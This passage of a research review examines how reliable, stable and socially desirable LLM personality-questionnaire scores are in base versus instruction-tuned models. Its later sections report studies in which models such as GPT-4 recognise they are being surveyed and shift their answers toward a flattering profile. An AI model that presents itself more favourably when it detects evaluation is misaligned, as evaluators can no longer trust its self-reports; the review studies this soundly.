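| Mixtral / Mixtral Instruct 8x7B | 0.16 or less | 0.82 or more | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The tuned model has the higher convergent correlation in every pair, both overall and on each of the five traits. For most base models, a profile's extraversion score on one test gives practically no information about its extraversion score on the other. Mistral 7B Instruct improves on its base model but still fails the reliability standard on every scale, so tuning doesn't guarantee a usable result.

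The preprint's figures for the Llama 2 chat models are slightly inconsistent. For the 70B version, the detailed table and the text give a convergent correlation of 0.80, while the summary table gives 0.82. For the 13B version, both tables give 0.82 and the text gives 0.83. These differences hardly affect the comparison with the base models, but the 70B model's discriminant gap is above the 0.40 threshold in one table (0.42) and below it in the other (0.39). The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, repeats the general conclusion that the evidence of reliability and validity is stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models.

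Among the tuned models, the convergent correlation rose with size, from 0.69 for Flan-PaLM 8B to 0.87 at 62B and 0.90 at 540B. GPT-4o also reached 0.90. For the base versions of Llama 2, it stayed at zero from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 is the only family in the study with several sizes of base model, so the evidence that scale alone doesn't help comes mostly from that family.

The tuned models mostly did better on the criterion tests as well. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security, all in the expected direction. In the base model PaLM 62B, openness correlated negatively with creativity, the reverse of the human pattern. But it did well on agreeableness, which correlated negatively with aggression, as expected. Within the PaLM family, size mattered more than tuning for this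 trait. PaLM 62B also had its highest alpha on agreeableness, so its answers may have been more meaningful on some traits than on others.

### Base models that fail in different ways

PaLM 62B and the base versions of Llama 2 both fail the reliability standard, but their answers are otherwise very different. In the base Llama 2 models, lambda-6 is never above 0.12, so the items of a scale barely predict each other. An alpha of 0.05 on a scale of 60 items corresponds to an average correlation between items of less than 0.001. These models' answers vary from item to item with no visible connection to the trait.

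PaLM 62B has a lambda-6 of 0.92 to 0.99 and an omega of 1.00 on all five scales, so its answers to a scale's items are highly predictable from one another, even though alpha falls to −0.55 on conscientiousness. A tendency to give similar answers to all items, reverse-keyed or not, would produce this combination. If the model gave the same answer to all 60 items of a scale within each profile, every item would predict the others perfectly, but alpha would be 0.59 with 24 reverse-keyed items and −0.68 with 27. The range of its actual alphas, −0.55 to 0.67, looks similar.

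Serapio-García and colleagues don't offer this explanation. Testing it would require separate averages for the positively keyed and reverse-keyed items, which Sühr and colleagues used to measure acquiescence. The BFI scores provide some indirect support. For each trait, PaLM 62B's 25th and 75th percentiles are identical, so at least half of the 1,250 profiles received the same score, as if the biographies had little influence. The contrast between the two groups of models may also partly reflect how the researchers obtained the answers, by ranking probabilities for PaLM and by constrained decoding for Llama 2.

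### What the biographies contribute

The 1,250 profiles come from a single model, so any difference between them comes from the prompt, which tells the model to answer as the person in the biography. Many of the biographies contain little more than jobs and tastes, but some nearly determine the answers. One person is usually very shy and has trouble getting along with family, another rarely goes out because of depression and anxiety, and another says people notice how organised they are. A model that reads "shy" and then gives low extraversion ratings throughout will have a high alpha. This shows that it can play a described person consistently, which is different from having a trait of its own.

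The mathematics of alpha makes this objection stronger. Let the model's rating of item i under prompt j be

xᵢⱼ = mᵢ + dᵢⱼ

where mᵢ is its average rating of the item over all prompts, and dᵢⱼ is the departure from that average under prompt j. Adding a constant to an item doesn't change its variance or its correlation with anything else, so mᵢ drops out of alpha and out of all the validity correlations. Yet a default personality that the model brought to every prompt would appear in mᵢ. One model could average 2 on extraversion and another 4, and their alphas could still be identical.

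Human reliability figures also don't depend on the average score. They describe how consistently a test distinguishes between people, and psychologists want to study those differences. In the model experiment, the researchers wrote most of the differences into the prompt.

A further experiment by Serapio-García and colleagues fits this reading. They added trait adjectives to the biographies at nine levels, which for extraversion ran from "extremely introverted" to "extremely extraverted". Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 to 4.98. Averaged over the five traits, its scores moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Scores for Mistral 7B Instruct, which has the lowest alphas of the tuned models, moved by only 0.78. The model with the most consistent answers was thus also among those whose scores changed most. The researchers did not run this experiment on the base models.

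Other studies also find high alphas when a prompt describes the respondent. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), the prompt describes the trait to be expressed, and alpha is between 0.87 and 0.94. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports BFI alphas of up to 0.99 for models that answer as generated characters, well above the human average of about 0.83. The same paper includes a random baseline that matches the average scores of a human sample but has an alpha near zero, so matching human averages doesn't require consistent answers. But *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, mentions role-playing settings in which some alphas fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

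The 1,250 profiles are 50 biographies repeated in 25 wordings each, which the researchers considered too little random variation for a conventional factor analysis. Significance tests that treat the profiles as 1,250 separate respondents will therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

The contrast between base and tuned models still holds, because both received the same biographies. But it concerns how well a model uses a description. To learn about the model's own tendencies, a researcher needs a source of variation other than the biographies. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* partly does this by calculating alpha separately for changes of persona and changes of parameter settings.

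Another option is to treat each model as one respondent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this with a questionnaire written for language models, whose five scales have alphas between 0.93 and 0.97. High reliability is therefore possible without biographies. But when the researchers measured the same intended dimensions with scenarios instead of direct statements, the order of the models was unrelated to their order on the direct statements, with an average correlation of −0.07. The two formats therefore lack convergent validity, which an alpha calculated within one format cannot measure.

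### Language understanding as an explanation

Reliability and validity improved with model size and instruction tuning, following the same pattern as reading comprehension, question answering and reasoning. To explain why tuning helps, Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms behind instruction following and language understanding also help a model emulate human traits.

This is largely compatible with the objection about the biographies. To get a high alpha in this design, a model has to read the description, work out what it implies for 60 statements and notice which are reversed. It also has to treat the prompt as an instruction and not just as text to continue. Instruction tuning is meant to improve all of these abilities, and none of them requires a settled personality.

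Flan-PaLM 62B shows one of the largest gains in convergent correlation, from 0.05 before tuning to 0.87 after. Its tuning used FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, such as translation and question answering. These tasks are quite different from conversations in which a model plays a helpful assistant, so the gain probably didn't come from acquiring an assistant's character.

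*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* provides more direct evidence that consistency depends on recognising what an item is about. The researchers rewrote the BFI's items to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a statement about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. They then measured eta-squared, the share of the variation between a model's item scores that depended on the trait each item was meant to measure. It fell in all eight tuned models, from an average of 0.49 to 0.24, where randomly assigned trait labels would give about 0.09. If the new items still measure the same trait, a model with a stable disposition should have been affected less.

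### Newer matched pairs

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of alphas on matched pairs released since Llama 2 and Mixtral, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of it. They suggest that tuning still makes answers more coherent in some tests, but that newer base models no longer score close to zero.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* has the comparison that best avoids the problem of the biographies. It includes four matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families. Each model answers the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire with the answer scale in both directions, and the two results are averaged. Eta-squared compares the items within a single model's answers, so no persona is needed. Eta-squared rose after tuning in all four pairs, and the average went from 0.417 to 0.613.

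Randomly assigned labels would give about 0.23 with ten values and 40 items. The base models' average of 0.417 is clearly higher, so their answers already depended partly on which value an item described. Their answers were much less consistent than those of the tuned models, but they were not noise like the Llama 2 base models' answers in the earlier study.

The tuned models' advantage also disappeared on the rewritten items, where the base models averaged 0.453 and the tuned models 0.447. In all four pairs, tuning had less effect on the rewritten items than on the originals (p = 0.0625, the lowest value a one-sided sign test can give with four pairs). On the BFI, tuning had no consistent effect of this kind. The gain from tuning is therefore real on one questionnaire, but it seems to depend on how easily a model can tell what the questions are about.

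Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can carry a person's traits over from one questionnaire to another. They used seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The data came from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, mood and loneliness. The prompt listed a student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model had to answer the others as that student would. Base and tuned models received the same text, without chat markers.

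The researchers then compared the correlations between scales in the models' answers with those in the students' answers. A slope of 1 in this comparison means the model's correlations are as large as the students' on average, and a slope above 1 means they are larger. Tuning raised the slope from 1.00 to 1.35 for Llama 3 8B and from 1.28 to 1.53 for Qwen 2.5 14B. The average increase over all seven pairs of base and tuned models was 0.22.

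These results are good evidence that base models can give coherent answers to a questionnaire. The change of method probably matters as much as the newer models. A base model can continue a list of completed items in the same style, and the list contains much more information about the respondent than four sentences about pets and favourite food. The results for Llama 2 may have been near zero because base models couldn't use the prompt well. A higher slope isn't necessarily better, since the tuned versions of the larger models overstate how closely the students' traits are correlated.

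*MindShift* (2025) suggests something similar for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long clinical questionnaire. Its prompts describe people with particular psychological tendencies. Most models had alphas of around 0.8, similar to people's. Versions without instruction tuning were only about 4% less accurate at shifting their scores in the direction the description implied. The published summary doesn't separate the alphas of base and tuned models, so it doesn't show whether the reliability gap has closed.

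Hsu and colleagues also trained a simple statistical predictor, called a probe, to estimate a student's answers from the model's internal activity just before it responded. The correlations recovered this way had almost the same slope in base and tuned models, at 1.63 and 1.70 for Llama 3 8B and 1.70 and 1.77 for Qwen 2.5 14B. Their control experiment showed that such probes can inflate the slope, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use when it answers. Still, the small difference suggests that these base models already represent much of what they need to answer as a particular person, and that tuning mainly makes this information show more strongly in the ratings.

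## Whether the scores stay the same when the test is repeated or reworded

A score is stable if a model gets about the same result each time it takes the test. A reliable scale can still give unstable scores. If a model answers as a talkative person in one run and as a quiet person in the next, its answers to the extraversion items are consistent within each run, so the scale is reliable, but its score changes a lot between runs. A score can also be stable when the answers are inconsistent, as in the earlier example of a model that answers 4 to every item.

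Besides the layout of the answer options, researchers can vary four things:

- Repeated sampling means running an identical prompt again. Only the random draw of tokens can change the answer, so at a temperature of 0, where the model always produces its most probable token, the answer should normally stay the same.
- Rewording means changing the phrasing of an item or of the instructions without changing the meaning.
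- Item order means asking the same questions in a different sequence. This can only matter if the model sees the earlier questions when it answers the later ones.
- Conversation history means keeping the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, as in a normal chat, instead of asking each question in a new conversation.

A model can be stable in one of these ways and not in another. For example, setting the temperature to 0 removes nearly all variation from repeated sampling, but slightly different wording may still change the answer.

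### Repeated tests of base and tuned models

Han and colleagues made the most direct comparison of stability before and after tuning. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which measures self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times under varying system prompts, so the results combine repeated sampling with a mild form of rewording. The study didn't test the effects of item order or conversation history.

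The researchers used Levene's test to check whether the base and tuned models' scores were equally spread out around their medians. The tuned models' scores varied less on five of the six traits: openness (p = 0.01), conscientiousness (p = 0.006), extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation (p < 0.001 for each of the last three). The difference for agreeableness was not significant (p = 0.54).

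The size of the reduction is less clear. The introduction gives a drop in "variability" of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, without naming the measure. A figure caption gives a drop of 60–66% in the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the median. Both could be correct if the first pair of numbers refers to standard deviations. A few unusual runs raise the standard deviation considerably but hardly affect the median absolute deviation, so the median absolute deviation would fall further if most of a tuned model's runs were nearly identical and a few were far off. The caption may instead name the wrong measure, since a 40% drop in the standard deviation is a 64% drop in the variance. Han and colleagues left both sets of numbers in place when they revised the preprint. They presented the work at the 2026 ICML conference, and in that abstract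 they claim greater stability without giving a percentage.

Han and colleagues compare the variance of base and tuned models' scores, but they don't mention first subtracting each model's own average. If they pooled the raw scores of six models, the variance includes the differences between models. Tuned models would then appear more stable simply because they resemble each other more, even if each one varied as much from run to run as its base version. Calculating the variance separately for each model and then comparing the six pairs would avoid this.

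### Links between self-regulation and the Big Five

Han and colleagues also examined whether the traits were related in the models as they are in people. They used linear regression to estimate how much a model's self-regulation score changes with each Big Five score.

| Trait | Direction expected from people | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Positive | Not significant (p = 0.068) | 15.23 |
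| Conscientiousness | Positive | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Extraversion | Mixed | Not significant (p = 0.324) | 23.33 |
| Agreeableness | Positive | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Neuroticism | Negative | Not significant (p = 0.543) | −16.27 |

All the coefficients shown are significant at p < 0.001. The paper describes the self-regulation score as standardised, but coefficients this large only make sense in raw questionnaire points. The coefficients can therefore be compared with each other but not with correlations.

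The tuned models match the human pattern on all four traits for which there is a clear expectation. Acquiescence alone can't explain this, because it would raise neuroticism along with the other four traits, giving all five coefficients the same sign. But a tendency to give flattering answers could. Calmness, sociability, curiosity and self-control are all desirable, so any model or prompt that produced more flattering answers would lower neuroticism and raise the other four traits along with self-regulation.

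The lower variance may also explain the stronger links. Random noise in a score weakens its measured relationship to anything else. If half the variation in the extraversion scores is noise, the estimated slope is half what it would be without the noise. Tuning could therefore strengthen the links just by making the answers less random, so the stronger links are not independent evidence that a personality has formed.

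### What a sharper answer distribution does to the variance

A tuned model usually concentrates its probability on one or two ratings, and this reduces the variance of its scores whether or not it has a trait. For a scale with k items,

variance of the score = (sum of the item variances + sum of the covariances between items) / k²

If the model draws each answer independently, the covariances are zero. If the items also have the same standard deviation σ, the score has a standard deviation of σ/√k. Reverse-keying makes no difference, because subtracting a rating from 6 leaves its variance unchanged.

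The table applies this to a ten-item scale. The second and third rows use the invented base model from the first section, which assigned probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 to the ratings 1 to 5. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises each of these probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them.

| Answers to every item | Standard deviation of one answer | Standard deviation of the ten-item score |
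|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, all equally likely | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Invented base model, temperature 1 | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Invented base model, temperature 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 4 nine times in ten, otherwise 5 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Always 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Going from random answers to "4 nine times in ten" reduces the standard deviation by 79%, more than any of the reductions that Han and colleagues report. Yet the second model doesn't respond to the content of the items any more than the first. Its variance would be exactly the same if it answered 4 to the positively keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones, as a mildly extraverted person would. The middle rows show that lowering a base model's temperature also makes it much more stable, without changing its weights.

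The variance did not fall for agreeableness, which is a small problem for this explanation. If tuning sharpened all the answers equally, the variance should have fallen on every trait. The exception is equally a problem for the view that tuning consolidates the whole personality. If the test pooled the tuned models, differences in how agreeable they appear could have hidden a drop in variance within each model.

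Separating the two explanations takes three steps. The first is to divide the variance into its sources:

total variance = average variance within one prompt + variance of the expected scores between prompts

The expected score is the average rating weighted by the model's probabilities. The first term measures how random the answers are when the prompt stays the same, and the second measures how much the wording matters. If tuning lowers only the first term, answers to the same prompt become more consistent, but rewording the prompt still changes the expected score as much as before.

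The second step is to lower the base model's temperature until its answer distributions have the same average entropy as the tuned model's, and then repeat the test. If the gap in stability closes, sharper answer distributions are enough to explain it.

Even a small second term doesn't prove a trait, since a model that gives all five ratings equal probability has an expected score of 3 under every wording. The third step is therefore to check the content by estimating the trait and the bias for each wording with the equations from Meyer and colleagues. If there is a trait, the trait estimate would stay clearly above or below the midpoint across wordings. A stable tendency to agree would show up in the bias instead. Han and colleagues released their code and data, so other researchers could do this third step with the existing answers. The first two steps need the models' probabilities or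 new runs.

### How much tuned models still change

Tuning doesn't make the scores fully stable. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this, PERSIST, and reported it in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They collected more than two million answers, giving each model the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad in 250 random orders. The model answered one item at a time with a single digit, and its earlier answers remained in the conversation. They then calculated the standard deviation of each item's ratings across all runs.

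The abstract mentions 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, while the methods section lists 29 models, including two closed Claude models. None of them is a base model, so the study shows how much instability remains after tuning, but not whether tuning reduced it.

Most of the experiments use a temperature of 0, which largely removes the effect of random sampling. When an answer changes, it is because the different context has made another rating the most probable one. A small change of context is less likely to do this when the model strongly favors one rating, so more certain answers can still be more stable. The data support this only partly. Items with less certain answers did tend to vary more, with a correlation of 0.465. But larger models gave steadier answers (p < 0.001) without being more certain of them (p = 0.934), so certainty doesn't explain their greater stability.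 Tosato and colleagues suggest that it may arise because larger models also gave more extreme scores, often outside the usual human range, and a rating close to the end of the scale has less room to move.

Models with more than 400 billion parameters still had standard deviations above 0.3, which Tosato and colleagues call substantial instability. However, an item has a standard deviation of 0.3 if its rating moves by one point in one run out of ten (as in the fourth row of the table above). If the items move independently of each other, a ten-item score has a standard deviation of 0.09. If a change of order moves them all in the same direction, the score's standard deviation is 0.3, which would be enough to change how a model compares with others. The study did not have a group of people answer the items in many different orders, so its results can't be compared with human variation. It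 also doesn't support the suggestion that the models lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, because the researchers measured only ratings and did not experiment with the architecture.

#### Rewording and conversation history

To test rewording, a Qwen3 model wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. The researchers then measured how much the standard deviations changed compared with reordering the original items. In another test, they used the paraphrased items with and without the conversation history. The effects depended on model size.

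| Change | 19 models below 50 billion parameters | 4 models with 50 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Adding paraphrases to a changed item order | No significant effect (p = 0.244) | More variation (p < 0.01) |
| Keeping the conversation history | More variation (p < 0.001) | Less variation (p < 0.001) |

The results for large models come from only four models. The researchers tested the effect of conversation history with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125 with only four pairs of numbers. They must therefore have counted the items as separate cases, so the result shows that the effect is consistent across items in these four models but not that it applies to large models in general. A correlation over all 23 models also indicates that history helps larger models more (−0.512, p = 0.0126).

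Small models may react to conversation history as the base models that Caron and Srivastava tested in 2022 did, whose scores shifted after a single completed item. If an early answer influences the later ones, each new order or wording can change the remaining answers in a different way. A large model that gives similar early answers in every run would instead answer the later items with the same self-description in its context each time. PERSIST doesn't test this explanation directly. A direct test would replace the model's early answers with different ones and measure how much the later answers shift to match.

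Tosato and colleagues also wrote versions of both questionnaires for language models, in which "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as with the original items (p = 0.286), so the instability is not just a result of asking software about human experiences.

The system prompt also affects stability. Models told to answer as a Buddhist monk gave steadier answers than the same models answering as an assistant (p = 0.005), and those told to answer as a person with schizophrenia gave less steady ones (p < 0.05). An antisocial persona had no significant effect (p = 0.260), although the abstract reports higher variability for "misaligned personas" in general. Since a short description can make a model's answers steadier than they are in the default assistant role, steady answers alone don't show that the assistant is the model's own character.

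#### Reasoning before the answer

Letting models reason before choosing a rating made their answers less stable. Tosato and colleagues compared versions with and without reasoning for Qwen3, DeepSeek and two Claude models from 2025 (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1). Item ratings varied more with reasoning in every family (all p < 0.01). In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the variation increased with each of the three levels of reasoning effort.

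Yet most of the models for which the researchers could measure it were more certain of the final digit after reasoning. The variance of an answer x after a piece of reasoning r explains how both can be true:

variance of x = average variance of x given r + variance of the expected x between different r

Suppose a model without reasoning answers 4 with probability 0.8, and 3 or 5 with probability 0.1 each. The standard deviation of its answers is 0.45. With reasoning, half of its runs produce an argument after which it always answers 5, and the other half produce one after which it always answers 3. The standard deviation rises to 1, even though each argument fully determines the rating, because the argument varies between runs.

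These experiments used a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. Writing out a long argument takes far more random draws than writing a single digit, so some of the extra variation probably comes from the sampling. The result still matters because many newer assistants reason by default. Measuring probabilities only at the end of the reasoning would make such a model look much more stable than it is.

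### Training towards a chosen personality

If ordinary tuning makes answers steadier, training on a particular personality might make them even steadier. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, using 2,467 essays by people labelled high or low on each Big Five trait. They trained models to write an essay matching a requested combination of traits. One version of the training data also included answers to part of a personality questionnaire.

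Each of the five traits can be high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles. The model was prompted to answer IPIP-NEO items as a person with one of these profiles, using a numerical, verbal or lettered answer scale. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and the table shows the range across the three scales.

| Model | Before this training | After training on essays | After training on essays and questionnaire answers |
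|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.65–1.88 | 1.40–1.44 | 1.30–1.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78–1.91 | 1.28–1.46 | 1.28–1.40 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.62–1.76 | 1.32–1.38 | 1.19–1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.52–1.81 | 1.23–1.30 | 1.21–1.32 |

The numbers fell by about 15% to 33%. The paper's table labels them variances, but its text calls them standard deviations. Variances are more plausible, because 2 is the highest possible standard deviation on this scale and would require a model to use only the ratings 1 and 5. Random answers give a variance of 2, and several of the untrained models come close to that.

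Rajput and colleagues conclude that the training makes the answers more robust to rewording. However, they calculated the variance over the 32 requested profiles, and a good model's answers should differ between profiles. A model that always answered 5 to "is talkative" for the extraverted profiles and 1 for the others would have a variance of 4 on that item. The trained models' lower variance could therefore mean that their answers depend less on the requested profile. To measure robustness to rewording, the researchers would have to keep the profile fixed and compare a model's scores across the three answer scales.

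The accuracy results don't suggest that the models learned the profiles. In the main comparison, no model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 complete profiles, and guessing would produce 1 on average. Gemma 7B got 3 right before training and 2 after. Preference optimisation produced at most 2 correct profiles, which was no better than supervised fine-tuning.

The study measures the effect of an additional round of training, which made the answers less spread out but didn't give the models the personalities in the essays. It also can't be used to compare base and tuned models, even though it calls the versions without this additional training "pre-trained". GPT-3.5-Turbo was already a chat assistant before the researchers trained it further, and they describe the standard versions of three other models as instruction-tuned.

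## The profile that tuning produces on Big Five and dark-triad tests

Tuning changes the level of the scores as well as their spread. In two comparisons of base and tuned models, the scores moved towards what most people would call a good personality. It is less clear whether this is a change in five separate traits, a single tendency to choose answers that sound good, or just a departure from random answers.

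### The direction of change on each trait

The most detailed figures come from the six matched pairs that Han and colleagues tested. They standardised each trait score, so one unit is one standard deviation. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a set of scores came from a base or a tuned model, using the five traits and self-regulation together. A positive coefficient means that a model with a higher score is more likely to be tuned.

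| Trait | Coefficient | p | Odds of being a tuned model, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | < 0.001 | × 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.041 | × 2.1 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | 0.739 | × 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | 0.089 | × 0.54 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | 0.003 | × 0.30 |

The coefficients are in log-odds. The openness coefficient is 1.48, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the model is tuned by e^1.48, or 4.4 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 9.2), if the other scores stay the same. The paper mistakenly treats this coefficient as a difference in scores and reports that tuned models are about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness.

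A simplified case shows how the two quantities are related. Suppose there is only one trait, half the models are tuned, and the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the group averages are Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of all the scores together, the coefficient is

β = Δ / (1 − Δ²/4)

A coefficient of 1.48 then corresponds to a distance of 1.06 standard deviations, so the coefficient can be well above the distance. The 1.06 figure isn't a corrected estimate, because the real regression has six scores and the two groups differ in spread.

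Because the regression includes all six scores, each coefficient describes what a trait adds once the others are known. The extraversion coefficient could therefore be near zero even if tuning raised extraversion, as long as openness and neuroticism already distinguished the groups. For the same reason, the negative coefficient for conscientiousness doesn't mean that tuned models score lower on it. Han and colleagues' chart of average scores does show higher openness and agreeableness and lower neuroticism after tuning, which supports the direction of those three results. The result for agreeableness is the weakest of the three, since its p-value of 0.041 would not be significant after correcting for six tests.

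Openness has the largest coefficient, but acquiescence inflates openness more than any other trait on the Big Five Inventory, so part of its rise could come from a stronger tendency to agree. That tendency would also raise neuroticism, which instead fell, so at least part of the shift depends on the content of the items.

### The same direction across many more models

Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models from 49 families. They first examined whether the items of five Big Five inventories are relevant to language models, a property psychologists call content validity. The original items, written for people, did not have sufficient content validity, but versions adapted for language models could. They then gave the best inventory to all the models. They also found that tuned variants shifted systematically towards socially desirable traits relative to their base models.

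Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in the scores, which limits how large the shift can be. If half of the 244 models were base models, a gap of 0.35 standard deviations between the two groups would account for the whole 3%. A smaller share of base models would allow a somewhat larger gap. Han and colleagues' standard deviations come from a different set of answers, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. A shift can also be systematic, going the same way in most families, and still be small compared with how much the scores vary for other reasons.

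Zierahn and colleagues also checked whether the models' scores separate into five distinct traits. In people, the traits are largely separate, so how organised someone is does little to predict how sociable they are. In the models, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. At a correlation of 0.92, one trait accounts for about 85% of the variance in another.

Han and colleagues' data don't show such a collapse. Their variance inflation factors, which measure how well the other scores in a regression predict each one, were all below 2. Two traits with a correlation of 0.92 would have factors of at least 6.5. The difference may come from the choice of models or the kind of correlation. Random variation in the answers weakens the correlations between raw scores, and Han and colleagues included base models, whose answers vary the most. If the 0.92 comes from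 a factor analysis, which estimates how the traits would correlate without that noise, both results could be right.

### Social desirability and the number of items in a prompt

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. On a Big Five test, this means high scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and a low score on neuroticism. People do this most when they have something to gain, such as when applying for a job. A language model could learn the same tendency from its training text, which contains many examples of how people present themselves, and from preference optimisation, which rewards answers that raters like.

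Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found that the size of the effect depends on how many questionnaire items the model sees at once. They used a 100-item Big Five test and varied the number of items in each prompt from 1 to 20. Each prompt started a new conversation, so the model couldn't see items from earlier prompts. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

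| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

GPT-4's profile depended on how many questionnaire items each prompt contained, even though the model and its training were the same. With one item per prompt, the profile was almost flat, and only agreeableness was more than a third of a point from the midpoint. With 20 items, the answers described a calm, kind, organised and curious personality.

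The other models changed less than GPT-4. When the number of items per prompt rose from 1 to 10, scores changed by an average of 0.71 points for GPT-4, 0.67 for Llama 3 70B, 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.34 for GPT-3.5 and 0.12 for Llama 2 70B chat. These are absolute differences, which count changes in either direction, so the smallest are weak evidence of a shift towards desirable answers. Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models have more of the bias. The abstract gives 1.20 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but GPT-4's figure comes from prompts with 20 items and Llama 3's from prompts with 10. At 10 items, GPT-4's figure is 1.06, which is very close to Llama 3's.

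Salecha and colleagues attribute the effect to the models' ability to infer that they are being evaluated. When shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. But recognition doesn't predict the size of the effect very well, since Claude 3 Haiku's scores changed by only 0.22 points, slightly less than PaLM 2's.

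A simpler mechanism could contribute to the pattern, but it can't fully explain it. A model that answers 20 items in one reply can see its first answers when it writes the later ones, so one flattering answer could lead to more. In their next test, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and gave it a single item, so it had no earlier answers to copy. Its answers still became more desirable, by about as much as if it had seen five items without being told this.

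They also checked whether acquiescence explained the effect. GPT-4's average change was 0.76 points with only positively keyed items and 0.37 with only reverse-keyed items, which used negations. An increasing tendency to agree could cause this difference, because agreeing makes a respondent look good on most positively keyed items and bad on most reverse-keyed ones. But the change on the standard test, which mixes both kinds, should then fall between those two figures, and it was 0.81. The negated wording is therefore a more likely reason for the smaller effect, and some of the shift remained even with only reverse-keyed items.

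None of the eight models Salecha and colleagues tested was a base model, and they left the role of preference tuning to later research. Their results still matter for comparisons of base and tuned models, because the apparent effect of tuning will depend on the test format. If GPT-4's unreleased base version scored close to 3 on every trait, testing one item at a time would show very little change from tuning, while testing 20 at a time would show a large change on all five traits.

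The format may also explain an apparent conflict with the results of Meyer and colleagues, whose 56 tuned models had trait estimates close to the midpoint of the scale. For that analysis, they gave each item in a fresh context, the condition in which GPT-4's profile was nearly flat. If they had put many items in one prompt, their estimates might have moved in the desirable direction.

### Five traits or one tendency to look good

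If tuning affects five separate traits, the size of the change on one should be only weakly related to the size of the change on another. If it produces a single tendency, all five should shift together, each in its desirable direction. The merged traits in Zierahn and colleagues' data and the uniform shift in GPT-4's scores both support the single tendency. Han and colleagues' results fit that explanation less well, although their regression can't show that extraversion and conscientiousness stayed the same.

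Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured the tendency directly. They gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented personas, each with a known position on all five traits. Every persona answered the questionnaire twice, once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. The effect size for each trait was

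d = average shift across the personas / standard deviation of the shifts

with the sign reversed for neuroticism, so that a positive value always means a more desirable score.

On an ordinary rating scale, all five traits moved in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 effects were statistically significant. (The measure rewards uniformity, so a small shift gives a large d if it is nearly the same for every persona.)

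The researchers then grouped the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair described different traits but were about equally desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated desirability on a nine-point scale, and the largest gap within a pair was 0.18. The model had to indicate which statement described the persona better and by how much. Only 4 of the 45 effects were now significant. The answers still reflected the personas, since the correlation between the intended and measured traits remained at 0.50 or higher for most models. This correlation was somewhat lower than when the models answered on a rating scale, but they also gave only half as many answers.

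The scoring formula shows why pairing removes the shift. If u is how well a statement fits the persona, the preference for the right-hand statement over the left-hand one is

preference = (u_right − u_left) / √2

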